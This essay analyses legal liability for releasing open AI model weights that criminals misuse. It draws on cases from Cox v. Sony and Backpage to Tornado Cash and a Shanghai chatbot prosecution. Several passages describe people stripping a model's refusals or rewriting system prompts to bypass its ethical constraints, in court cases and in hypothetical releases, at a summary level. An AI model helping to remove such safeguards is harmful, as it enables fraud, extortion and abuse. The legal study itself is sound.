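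The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Kagan doubted that even selling to known rogue dealers, with nothing more, could ever amount to aiding and abetting. In a separate opinion quoted by Howe (2025) in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson criticised Mexico for faulting a whole industry over practices that legislatures had chosen not to prohibit. Developers who publish weights could make a similar argument.

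The most sweeping of the three rulings came on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers, some of whom used it to share music illegally. A firm working for the record companies traced the sharing to particular connections and sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but cut off only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying. The record companies produced messages in which staff resisted acting on the notices because they wanted to protect revenue. Cox answered that its warnings had ended 98 per cent of the identified infringement. A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the sum recalculated but upheld liability, on the ground that Cox had supplied a product knowing that the recipient would use it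 to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this in two ways. The first is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as the makers of the file-sharing program Grokster did when they marketed it for that purpose. The second is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Court had used the second test in 1984 to protect Sony's Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy films for sale but also to record a programme and watch it later. Internet access clearly has substantial lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe. Its knowledge of infringement, even combined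 with a failure to do more to stop it, did not prove intent.

Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed that there were only two routes to liability. She would also have allowed claims for ordinary aiding and abetting. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet company would face no liability for selling a connection to a customer who said he needed it because a more scrupulous provider had cut him off for years of piracy. She added that the decision left providers with little reason to meet the conditions of copyright law's safe harbour.

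Her own test starts from a traditional principle of civil law, that someone who acts while certain, or nearly certain, of a result can be treated as having intended it. A person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone may be an accomplice even if he would rather nobody got hurt. Cox was not liable even under this broader test, because a notice identified only a connection, which might be used by a family, a neighbour who had the password, or thousands of customers of a smaller internet company. Cox might be practically sure that somebody would use the connection to infringe again and still not know who.

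Commentators immediately saw that the decision reached beyond internet providers. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, it seems to have abandoned the test of knowledge plus material contribution that appeals courts had used for more than fifty years. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies as well over infringement by their users. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, could imagine lawyers citing it in future disputes about AI systems that go wrong though no one designed them to.

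### How far the civil rulings reach into criminal law

*Smith & Wesson* carries over best to criminal cases. Mexico was suing for damages, but the justices used federal aiding-and-abetting law to decide whether the manufacturers had aided the dealers' crimes. That law concerns responsibility for someone else's crime, as the *Congressional Digest* extract from the opinion explains. The justices illustrated its principles with *Direct Sales*, a criminal conspiracy case. *Taamneh* likewise borrowed its central idea from criminal cases, including *Rosemond*. The justices decided both suits on the complaints alone, without a trial, asking whether the plaintiffs' allegations would be enough if true, whereas a prosecutor with the same facts would have to prove them beyond reasonable doubt.

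*Cox* offers weaker protection. The Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringement. Judges created it, and Thomas was reluctant to extend it without instructions from Congress. That reasoning does not apply in a criminal case, because the federal criminal code punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime. So a prosecutor need not show that a product was advertised for crime or useless for anything else. If a ransomware gang told a developer which hospital it planned to attack, and the developer tuned the model to that hospital's systems, the model's thousands of lawful uses would be no defence. Sotomayor's opinion attracted only two votes, but a criminal court is likely to find it more useful on this point than the majority's.

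None of the rulings prevents a legislature from requiring less than intent. *Taamneh* interpreted a civil remedy for terrorism, and *Cox* interpreted a judge-made part of copyright law. Congress could amend either statute, as the Congressional Research Service notes in the case of copyright, or create a crime that requires only knowledge or recklessness. State courts interpret their own criminal codes, and foreign courts have their own rules. German judges nevertheless drew a similar distinction when they acquitted the operators of the CyberBunker data centre of aiding their customers' crimes but convicted them of another offence.

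### The two releases

Release A is the easier case. The company knows that someone will misuse its model, which is about what the gun manufacturers knew. It has no particular criminal in mind, gives nobody special treatment and has tried to make misuse harder. Under current American case law, it is not an accomplice. That remains true when the first ransomware attack is traced to its model, because the company learns of the attack only after the release, which was the only act it could have reconsidered.

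The argument for convicting the company in release B begins with *Direct Sales*. The warnings were credible and specific, and they arrived while the company could still hold the new model back or add safeguards. It knew the crime, the method and the kind of victim. It then supplied a better version of the tool the criminals were already using. Unlike Direct Sales, which stopped listing its largest lots after the Bureau's visit, this company changed nothing. A prosecutor could add that a model with strong hacking skills, like a machine gun but unlike sugar, is dangerous enough to put its supplier on notice of possible criminal use. The prosecutor could also argue that being nearly certain of the next attack should count as wanting it.

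The defence would rely on the FedEx case and point out that FedEx knew more than the developer does. The courier had the names of two pharmacy groups and could have refused their parcels without inconveniencing anyone else. The developer has no names, and it cannot refuse the gang without refusing every hospital, university and programmer who wants the same file. It does not seek the gang's business or earn anything from it, whereas Direct Sales chose to offer discounts, pressed its customer to buy more and earned part of its income from the sales. The developer's best answer on near-certainty is Sotomayor's account of *Cox*, since even her broader test required Cox to know something about who would commit the wrong.

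On the present cases, the defence has the stronger argument.

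## When a service counts as built for crime

The company in release B probably escapes conviction as an accomplice because it gives ransomware gangs only the help it gives everyone else. Defendants who lost went further by telling drug dealers how to pack parcels, rewording prostitution advertisements or wiping phones that the police had seized, and courts inferred from this help that they wanted the crimes to succeed. Some of them only wrote and sold software, which puts them close to a person who publishes a modified model.

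### Silk Road

Ross Ulbricht opened Silk Road, an online market on the Tor network, in 2011. Tor hides its users' locations, and customers paid in bitcoin. Most of the trade was in illegal drugs, and the site took a commission on every sale. Before trial, Ulbricht's lawyers argued that he had only run a website where other people did business. In 2014 Judge Katherine Forrest refused to dismiss the charges on that ground. She compared him to a builder who makes a drug dealer's "dream house" by putting in secret exits and hiding places for drugs.

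The trial evidence covered more than the site's design. The site gave sellers a guide that included advice to vacuum-seal drugs so that dogs and scanners would miss them. FBI agents seized Ulbricht's laptop while he was logged in as the site's administrator, and found a journal describing how he grew hallucinogenic mushrooms so that the new market would have something to sell. In February 2015 a jury convicted him on all seven counts, including drug trafficking and conspiracy. Forrest sentenced him to life without parole, and an appeals court upheld the judgment in 2017. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. The pardon did not overturn any ruling, so prosecutors can still cite Forrest's reasoning, though it does not bind other judges.

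### Backpage

Backpage is a harder case because its business was partly lawful. The website ran classified advertisements, and an advertisement for an escort is not necessarily an offer to sell sex. Prosecutors relied on the Travel Act, which punishes anyone who uses the internet or another interstate facility intending to promote certain illegal businesses, including prostitution. According to Just Security, the intent the Act requires is similar to that of an accomplice.

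Judge Diane Humetewa set out the prosecution's evidence in *United States of America v. Michael Lacey, et al* (2024). Much of it came from Carl Ferrer, who ran Backpage day to day, later bought it, and pleaded guilty. Staff deleted explicit words and pictures from advertisements but published the rest. Ferrer testified that the moderators' priority was to coach prostitution advertisers rather than ban them. The site gave its largest advertisers access to managers who advised them on wording. It also exchanged links with The Erotic Review, where men reviewed prostitutes, and for years paid that site $4,000 a month. Under public pressure, Backpage removed the links but let advertisers keep the identification numbers that led to their reviews. When safety consultants recommended screening advertisements bought with prepaid cards, a possible sign of trafficking, executives refused because up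 to 70 per cent of transactions used such cards. According to a presentation for possible buyers of the company, its ordinary classified section provided "plausible deniability".

The indictment alleged that Backpage also capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Just Security lists this among the ways prosecutors tried to prove intent. It remained an allegation, and the judge upheld the convictions because of the editing, the coaching and the link deal.

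The November 2023 verdicts in the Backpage case were mixed. The jury convicted only Scott Spear, the executive who supervised Ferrer, of promoting prostitution through particular advertisements, and for just 17 of the 50 in the indictment. It convicted the chief financial officer, John Brunst, of conspiring to promote prostitution but acquitted him over all 50 advertisements. It acquitted two managers, Andrew Padilla and Joye Vaught, of all charges. It convicted Michael Lacey, a co-founder, of one count of money laundering and could not agree on most of the other charges against him.

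Lacey knew what the advertisements were for, supported legalising prostitution and became very rich from the site. Humetewa nevertheless found too little direct evidence that he intended to promote the businesses behind the advertisements named in the charges, because he had not edited them or coached the people who placed them. She relied on a 1974 appeals ruling in favour of manufacturers of gambling equipment who had no financial interest in, or control over, the distributors they supplied. A company that publishes weights for free has even less connection with its users. Lacey still faced liability for 17 of the advertisements, because American conspiracy law can make each member of a conspiracy responsible for the others' foreseeable crimes.

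In August 2024 Humetewa sentenced Spear and Brunst to ten years in prison and Lacey to five, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Owners of Notorious Prostitution Website Backpage Sentenced*. That November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, released Lacey on bail but refused the other two. It considered Lacey's challenge to his single conviction "fairly debatable". Courthouse News reported that the question was whether he could be guilty of concealing money if he had filed tax forms about it. The department's *US v. Backpage* page, whose latest entry is from September 2025, lists no ruling on the appeals themselves.

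The appeals could still change what the case stands for. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which the free-speech group filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others, argues that prosecutors never showed any defendant on trial had seen a charged advertisement. Humetewa had considered a similar argument and found that Spear's work on the site's editing policies and Ferrer's dealings with advertisers were sufficient. Ferrer had personally given a discount code to the woman who placed eight of the 17 advertisements. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Humetewa, a distributor who shapes a product for a class of criminals will not be able to defend itself by saying it never met the individuals.

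FIRE also argues that the conviction would make every online publisher nervous about moderating, and Brown (2024), writing in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the prosecution's whole rationale bogus. The same worry applies to AI, where a developer that trains its model to refuse some requests should not have those refusals held against it when they fail. The Backpage evidence would give prosecutors little help in arguing otherwise, because Backpage's editors removed the signs of an illegal offer and then published the offer.

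### Phones for traffickers

Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, sold BlackBerry phones from which it had removed the camera, microphone and satellite navigation. The phones sent encrypted messages, and the company could erase the phones remotely. Many businesses want most of these features, and some ordinary phones have them. The evidence against the chief executive, Vincent Ramos, instead concerned how the company sold and ran its service. He told undercover officers posing as drug traffickers that the company had made the product "specifically for this", and the company erased phones after customers reported that the police had taken them. Ramos pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy in 2018. He was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019 and agreed to forfeit $80 million.

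European police treated EncroChat and Sky ECC as similar businesses. French investigators broke into EncroChat's network in 2020, when it had about 60,000 users, and a joint French, Dutch and Belgian operation did the same to Sky ECC the following year. Thousands of users have since gone to prison, but their convictions do not establish what the sellers intended. France obtained the extradition of several people it accused of running EncroChat. American prosecutors indicted Sky ECC's chief executive in March 2021, alleging that he had built the network to help traffickers avoid the police, which he denied. By early 2025, no French or American court had announced a verdict on anyone accused of running either network.

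Australian police charged the alleged creator of a third network, Ghost, in September 2024 with supporting a criminal organisation, among other offences. They accused him of selling modified phones to criminals for about A$2,350 with six months of service. A charge doesn't prove intent, so Phantom Secure remains the strongest precedent of the four. But it is still limited as a precedent, because Ramos pleaded guilty and much of the case against him rested on his own words.

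### Software sold to hackers

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling another person's computer remotely. Network administrators routinely use such tools, but NanoCore could also record keystrokes, steal passwords and switch on a webcam without the owner noticing. Huddleston sold it for $25 on Hack Forums, a site popular with people who break into computers, though he maintained that he had written it for administrators and parents on small budgets. He could disable a buyer's copy through his own licensing program, and sometimes did when he learned of abuse.

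Federal prosecutors in Virginia charged Huddleston with aiding his customers' intrusions, though he had hacked nobody himself. The customers had used NanoCore against more than 100,000 computers. Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017 and admitted he knew some buyers intended to use NanoCore for crime. He had also supplied his licensing program to a student who sold a keystroke recorder to thousands of people. A judge sentenced Huddleston to 33 months in prison.

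The case of Colton Grubbs, in Kentucky, was similar. Grubbs sold a remote-access tool called LuminosityLink to more than 6,000 customers for about $40 each and described it as software for administrators. But his advertising stressed that buyers could install it without the victim's knowledge and that it resisted antivirus programs, and he helped customers use it on computers they had no right to access. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison in 2018.

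Both men gave up their argument about lawful uses when they pleaded guilty, so no court has ruled on it. The pleas still show that American prosecutors will treat the author of a general-purpose program as an accomplice if he sells it where criminals shop and knows what they buy it for. Prosecutors would have far less evidence against an author who puts a modified model on an ordinary hosting site, charges nothing and has no list of customers.

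The Supreme Court decided a civil dispute over distributed software in *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that people used to copy music and films directly from one another's computers. Neither company could see which files its users were exchanging, so neither knew of particular infringements at a time when it could have prevented them. A lower court had ruled in their favour largely for that reason.

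All nine justices rejected that result. They held that anyone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by clear expression or other affirmative steps, is liable for the infringement that follows. Both companies had tried to attract users of Napster, an earlier service that courts had shut down for infringement. Neither had tried to develop a filter, and both earned more from advertising as use of their software grew. The Court added that none of a missing filter, ordinary technical support or product updates could prove intent by itself. Grokster settled, and a trial judge later found StreamCast liable.

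Under *Grokster*, a distributor that cannot see what its users do can still be liable for what it encouraged them to do, so being unable to see them would not protect the modifier in release C. The case also helps the company in release A, which, like Cox, promoted no crime and can argue that ordinary support for its model does not prove that it encouraged any.

### Laws against hacking tools

Legislatures have also made some programs illegal to distribute. Under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, member states must punish people who make or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data or damaging systems. The maker or distributor must also act without right and intend someone to use the program for such an offence. The treaty exempts authorised security testing. Prosecutors can bring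 this charge before any attack occurs, whereas they generally have to wait for an attack before charging someone with aiding it.

The word "adapted" matters most for open weights, because a person who alters somebody else's general-purpose model might create a prohibited tool without having built the model. The word "primarily" makes this harder to show, because a model with its refusals removed can still translate letters and summarise contracts, and hacking may be a tiny part of its use.

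Germany's section 202c, in force since 2007, covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes. Security professionals feared that it would outlaw their everyday tools and challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints, but it explained that a program's author must have developed or modified it with the intention that it be used for crime, and that this intention must be outwardly apparent. It is not enough that the program is suitable for crime. The advertisement in release C would fit the court's description well, but publishing a strong general-purpose model, as in release A, would not.

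British law is stricter on distributors. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act punishes anyone who makes, adapts or supplies an "article", including a program, intending it to be used for a computer crime. It separately punishes anyone who supplies an article *believing* that it is likely to be used for such a crime, whatever it was designed for, with a maximum sentence of two years. The Crown Prosecution Service softens this second offence by telling prosecutors to consider whether a program is widely available through legitimate channels and has many lawful users.

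Under the literal wording of the statute, the company in release B has reason to worry, because it publishes the successor after the police have warned it about the earlier model. It would argue in its defence that "likely" must mean more than the near-certainty that one person among millions will misuse a popular program, because otherwise supplying almost any useful security tool would be a crime. The prosecution guidance supports that reading but does not bind a court.

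These laws concern crimes against computers, so they do not cover a model tuned to write fraudulent investment letters. Britain has had to create a separate offence for image generators made to produce child abuse material. The United States ratified the Budapest Convention but reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to programs made for damaging data or systems, a category that includes much ransomware. An American prosecutor pursuing release C would therefore probably have to rely on accomplice or conspiracy law.

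### Alien Chat

A Chinese obscenity case is the closest any criminal court has come to punishing someone for removing a language model's restraints. The case concerned Alien Chat, a companion app whose users paid to talk with invented characters. Its makers, a small Shanghai company, did not train the underlying model, which China Daily describes as an overseas model that they integrated into their own software. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced the app's developer and its operator to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for producing obscene material for profit.

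The defendants changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app gives the model before a user types anything. According to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the court found that they had written and modified these prompts to "bypass the ethical constraints" of the model. In the court's view, this had turned the app into a tool that could keep producing pornography. The change answered the defence that the machine or the user had written the offending words, because the model's own restraints would have prevented much of this output and the defendants had acted to get round them.

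The court also examined 12,495 conversations sampled from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, or 29 per cent, as obscene. That is a substantial share, but the sample covered fewer than one in a hundred of the app's 24,000 paying users. A lawyer for one defendant, named Wang, said his client never intended to build a pornographic chatbot. In January 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the appeal to obtain expert opinions on technical issues (Zhang 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*).

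ComplexDiscovery reads the verdict as placing responsibility on whoever controls a model's prompts and configuration. On that reading, the verdict creates much more legal risk for people who modify a model than for its original developer. Even against modifiers, it should be used cautiously, because the defendants ran a paid service and kept its chat histories, and the court treated them as producers of the obscene text. A person who uploads a model file produces nothing for the people who download it. China also punishes written pornography that would be lawful in most Western countries.

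Other Chinese courts have since punished people less directly involved in producing the output. The OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content Lead* (2026) records convictions of people who sold AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. Selling a tutorial is closer to what a modifier does than running a chat service is, and it is also the kind of specific help that counted against Backpage and Grubbs. The OECD's *Chinese Court Sentences Six for Using Jailbroken AI to Produce and Sell* (2026) describes a separate case in Zhejiang province, where a court sentenced people who had bypassed a model's safeguards and used it to generate and sell the images themselves.

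### Three factors, applied to release C

Just Security compares Backpage with FedEx, whose prosecution collapsed, and identifies three things that help a judge or jury to infer a defendant's purpose:

- **How detailed the help was.** Backpage rewrote individual advertisements. FedEx carried parcels.
- **Who benefited.** Advice on disguising a prostitution advertisement is useful only to someone selling sex, whereas FedEx gave pharmacies the service it gave everybody.
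- **What the business sought.** Backpage built its growth around escort advertisements, while online pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's trade.

These are a practitioner's inferences from two cases, one of which never reached a verdict, and no court has adopted them as a test. They also overlap, since a business that seeks criminal customers will usually give them special help. But they fit the other convictions well. Silk Road's packing advice, Phantom Secure's remote wiping and Grubbs's customer support were all services that an honest customer would rarely need.

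In release C, the modifier's aims are the easiest factor to prove, because the advertisement offers the model for ransomware attacks. Few defendants advertise a criminal use so openly. The other two factors are weaker than they first appear, because removing refusals does not tailor a model to extortion, and a hospital's security team can download the same file. The case against the modifier would be much stronger if he had trained the model on working ransomware or answered a buyer's questions about destroying backups.

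The advertisement should still be enough to prove purpose, because *Grokster* and the guilty pleas suggest that lawful uses do not protect a seller who promotes the unlawful one. An American prosecutor would then need to show that the modifier contributed to an actual crime. Huddleston's and Grubbs's customers had bought licences, so investigators could link the sellers to intruders. With an anonymous free download, investigators would have no such link unless they found the file on an attacker's computer. German prosecutors could avoid this problem by charging the distribution itself.

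Release C does not change the legal position of the company behind release A. The advertisement belongs to the modifier, and the company neither wrote it nor gained from it.

### The modifier who says it is for research

A harder case is a graduate student who trains the refusals out of the same model, publishes it on the same hosting site and explains that it is for studying how fragile safety training is. The file could be identical to the one in release C. Just Security gives deliberately configuring a model to bypass its safety filters as an example of conduct that prosecutors would look for, and the student has done that. So the change to the model cannot distinguish the student's release from release C.

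The student's statement of purpose helps, but a court would not simply accept it. Grubbs also called his program a tool for administrators, and Backpage presented itself as a general classifieds site. Those descriptions failed because the defendants' conduct contradicted them. A court would ask whether the student published measurements of the change's effects, what training data the student used, and where the link was posted. It would also look closely at any correspondence. Ignoring a stranger who asks how to use the model to get past a company's antivirus software is not assistance, but replying with working instructions would be hard to reconcile with a research purpose.

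If the facts are favourable, all three factors support the student, who gives no help with any particular crime, releases the same file to everyone, and has no interest in criminal customers. Such a person would not be liable under American accomplice law or the German provision, and Article 6 would require proof of an intention that the student lacks. The British offence of supplying an article believed likely to be used for crime could still apply, because a researcher can be sincere about the purpose and also believe that some of the strangers who download the file will probably use it to break into computers.

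## Whether liability depends on keeping control

The graduate student can delete the modified model from the hosting site but cannot delete the copies that other people have made. Every weight distributor is in this position, and the makers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash put themselves in it on purpose. They wrote programs that handled other people's money, then made it impossible for anyone, including themselves, to change or stop the programs. A Dutch court sent one of the makers to prison and held that this arrangement did not excuse him. An American appeals court held that the arrangement meant the programs could not be sanctioned. In New York, a jury convicted a second maker on one of three charges, and as of late August 2026 the judge had not decided whether to uphold the conviction.

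### How Tornado Cash worked

Ethereum is a public ledger, kept on many computers, that records every transfer of its currency, ether. Anyone can follow a payment from one address to the next, although the ledger does not name the addresses' owners. It also stores small programs called smart contracts, which can hold ether and pay it out automatically when someone meets the conditions written into them.

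Tornado Cash opened in August 2019 and used these contracts to keep payments from being traced. A user chose one of four pools, each with a fixed deposit of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, so nobody could match a withdrawal to a deposit by its size. Each deposit produced a secret code, which Foley's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* calls a cryptographic note. To withdraw, the user named a different address and supplied a mathematical proof that they held a valid note, without revealing which one. The contract checked the proof and sent the ether to that address. An observer could see money entering and leaving the pool but could not tell which deposit a withdrawal came from.

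The fee charged on every Ethereum transaction could still expose a user, because paying it from an old address would have linked the withdrawal to that address. Relayers, which were servers run by various outsiders, prevented this by submitting the withdrawal for the user, paying the fee and deducting it from the money withdrawn. The founders also supplied a website, which most people needed to avoid dealing with the contracts directly.

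At first the founders could alter the pool contracts. In May 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than a thousand volunteers, and after that no one could change the pools, remove them or keep anyone out. The founders also moved the website onto a file-sharing network with no central server, which made it very hard to take down. They kept improving the website and the relayer software. In December 2020 they announced that holders of a new token, TORN, would govern the project by voting, though they could not change the pools.

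Published weights resemble the pools, because they stay as they are and anyone can use them. The website and the relayer software correspond to whatever a developer keeps doing after a release, such as maintaining a download page, answering questions or publishing a new version. But each pool contract broke the money trail itself, on a shared network, whenever someone used it, while a model file does nothing until a user loads it on a computer. The Tornado Cash founders also ran the pools for nine months before giving up control of them, whereas a developer who publishes weights gives up control of the model by releasing it.

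### The case against Roman Storm

In 2023 federal prosecutors in New York charged two of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate American sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Semenov was still wanted when Storm stood trial in July 2025.

The third charge came under section 1960 of the federal criminal code. A business can violate that section by failing to register with the Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, or by moving money that it knows comes from crime. Prosecutors initially charged both versions. In an April 2025 memorandum, Blanche told them to stop charging regulatory violations in cryptocurrency cases, and on 15 May they dropped the registration version (Raymond and Akbari 2025, *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*) but kept the other. Steptoe's *DOJ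 Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* warned against taking the dropped charge as agreement that a service must control its customers' money before the law applies to it.

Storm's main argument before trial was that users kept "total independent control" of their funds (DLA Piper, 2024), so Tornado Cash transmitted nothing. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this in the autumn of 2024, holding that section 1960 requires a defendant to play some role in transferring funds but not to control them (Fenwick, *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*). Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* criticised her for reading the statute without the regulations and the 2019 FinCEN guidance, which had led developers to believe that control was the test. Coin Center nevertheless conceded that the charge of knowingly moving criminal money might survive, since it did not depend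 on those regulations. Failla gave her reasons orally in a conference call, and they do not bind other courts.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, both sides at trial agreed that Storm had laundered nothing himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that some people used it lawfully. They disagreed over whether he had willingly taken part. In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, prosecutors say that Storm and his partners created the core features, paid for essential infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million. They also say Storm kept it running after the FBI had publicly blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for the Ronin hack, whose proceeds were passing through the pools. The defence answered that Storm had no agreement with any criminal and no control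 over the pools when the thieves used them.

On 6 August 2025 the jury found Storm guilty of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. It could not agree on the laundering or sanctions charges. Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial* wrongly reported that jurors had acquitted him of the sanctions charge. The difference matters because prosecutors can retry a defendant on a charge after a deadlock but not after an acquittal.

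Storm's argument that he lacked control may have had little to do with the one charge on which he was convicted, though Mayer Brown concludes that it did not persuade the jury. Failla had already ruled that section 1960 does not require control, so a juror could have believed everything Storm said about the pools and still convicted him for his part in moving the money. The argument mattered more to the laundering and sanctions charges, on which the jury could not agree.

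### What counts as a continuing act

On 30 September 2025, Storm asked Failla to acquit him despite the verdict, arguing that no reasonable jury could have convicted him on the evidence. DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) recounts his lawyers' argument that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it. The Fund campaigns for developers like him. Failla heard more than three hours of argument on 9 April 2026. The fullest accounts come from The Rage, which sympathises with the defence.

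Judge Failla pressed the prosecutor, Ben Arad, to say when Storm's conduct became criminal. Arad accepted that building and running Tornado Cash was lawful, but argued that once Storm knew criminals were using it, everything he did to further the service was a crime. Arad said Storm did not have to shut the service down, because he could have walked away. The breadth of this argument troubled Failla. She compared Tornado Cash to Windows, whose improvements please criminals as well as everyone else, and said it "can't be that improvement to a website on that level" matters, according to L33tz in *Acquittal For Storm?*. But she rejected the defence's claim that prosecutors were punishing Storm for doing nothing, because the prosecution's case rested on things he had done.

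Much of the argument concerned where the service ended and the unchangeable code began. Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, called the website a neutral tool and said it was inessential because people could reach the pools without it. Failla asked whether a step had to be essential to further a conspiracy, and said she had not seen the neutral-tool argument in case law. Arad treated the website, the relayers and the pools as one business. He said Tornado Cash made the transfer because the relayer wrote the withdrawal to the ledger. He also accused Storm of lying to a lawyer for BitMart, a cryptocurrency exchange that thieves had robbed. Storm had told the lawyer that he could not recover the money because he did not control the pools, but Arad argued that he controlled the protocol as a whole.

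Both claims about control may be partly right, because Storm had no power over the pools but had some over the website through which most people reached them. He and his partners used that power in 2022 when they added Chainalysis software to the site to screen out sanctioned addresses. Prosecutors called the screening window dressing, and one of their witnesses had testified at trial that Storm could have built a register of users instead.

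The prosecution's best example of a harmful improvement was the new relayer registration system that the founders introduced in early 2022. Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today* reports that Arad said the system made users harder to trace and raised demand for TORN, which the founders held. Klein replied that Storm never earned relayer fees, and another defence lawyer cited the case of the sugar sellers. According to court documents described in The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, ran a relayer in 2022 to earn fees.

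Days before the hearing, the parties had also disagreed about the new *Cox* ruling. Storm's lawyers said it supported him. Prosecutors called it "inapposite", Inner City Press (2026) reported. The prosecutors have a point, since *Cox* interprets copyright law, but the hearing raised a similar question about what a business that keeps serving everybody does for wrongdoers beyond what it does for other customers.

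On 25 August 2026 Failla set a retrial for 26 April 2027 on the laundering and sanctions charges, which carry a combined maximum of 40 years. She had not ruled on the acquittal motion, and her ruling may avoid the question of control, because much of the hearing concerned whether any part of the alleged conspiracy took place in New York, where neither Storm nor his partners lived.

### An offence with no AI counterpart

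Storm's conviction is less of a precedent for AI than it looks. According to a U.S. Department of Justice charging document from an unrelated case, section 1960 makes it a felony to knowingly conduct, control, manage, supervise, direct or own an unlicensed money transmitting business. Prosecutors relying on the part of the section about criminal proceeds must show that the defendant knew where the money came from, but not that he wanted the thefts to succeed. This made the charge easier to prove than conspiracy to launder.

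No federal statute does the same for AI. Publishing weights needs no licence, and Congress has not made it a felony to run a model knowing that some requests come from criminals. Even if it had, the law would still need to define whether publishing a file counts as running a model. Section 1960 avoids that problem because money has to pass through someone or someone has to move it, so Failla could identify a transfer in which Storm could play "some role". When a gang runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer plays no role in the session.

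The sanctions charge would carry over better, since sanctions law covers much more than banking. A developer that tuned a model for the Lazarus Group would clearly be at risk of prosecution. If a developer only published a model, part of the dispute would be over whether Congress's exemption for "informational materials" applied. Coin Center says Treasury regulations narrow that exemption in an attempt to exclude software. Failla followed the regulations. Nobody has tested whether the exemption covers weights.

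The Samourai Wallet case has the same limit. Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill made a bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixing feature. Like the Tornado Cash founders, they never held users' coins, but they ran a central server that coordinated the mixing, and prosecutors alleged that they promoted it to criminals. Both pleaded guilty in the summer of 2025 to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that moved criminal proceeds. Galeotti then gave his speech defending well-meaning developers, but that November a judge still sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. Because they pleaded guilty, the court did not rule on whether a business must control the money. On the facts, a developer who only publishes a model resembles the Samourai founders less than the Tornado Cash founders, because Samourai's mixing depended on the founders' server.

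### The Dutch judgment against Alexey Pertsev

The third founder, Alexey Pertsev, who lived near Amsterdam, also made the argument about control. The Court of East Brabant (2024) addressed it directly when it convicted him of habitual money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison.

Dutch law punishes anyone who conceals or disguises where criminal property came from, where it went or who owns it, even if they never hold the property. The judges found that Tornado Cash itself did the concealing, so it was not merely a tool in the user's hands. They held Pertsev responsible because he and his partners had conceived, made and operated it, and it worked as they had intended. Nobody could stop or alter the contracts, but the judges said that these properties resulted from "conscious choices by the designers" and did not excuse them. Rechtspraak's *Developer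 of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, the Dutch judiciary's own summary, states that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way of doing so.

The court gave no weight to the vote that made TORN holders the formal governors. Pertsev, his partners and a couple of investors had received 30 per cent of the ten million tokens, few other people voted, and the team sometimes made changes without asking anyone.

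Dutch law set a lower bar for intent than American law does for aiding and abetting. It was enough that Pertsev knowingly accepted a significant chance that the ether came from crime, which lawyers call conditional intent, and the judges found that he did. International bodies had warned since 2014 that criminals used mixers. He had discussed thefts in group chats, and his phone held messages from police forces asking for help. Stolen ether made up almost 30 per cent of what entered the pools, worth $2.2 billion. Storm's lawyers, using a different method or period, told Failla that criminal money never exceeded 15 per cent.

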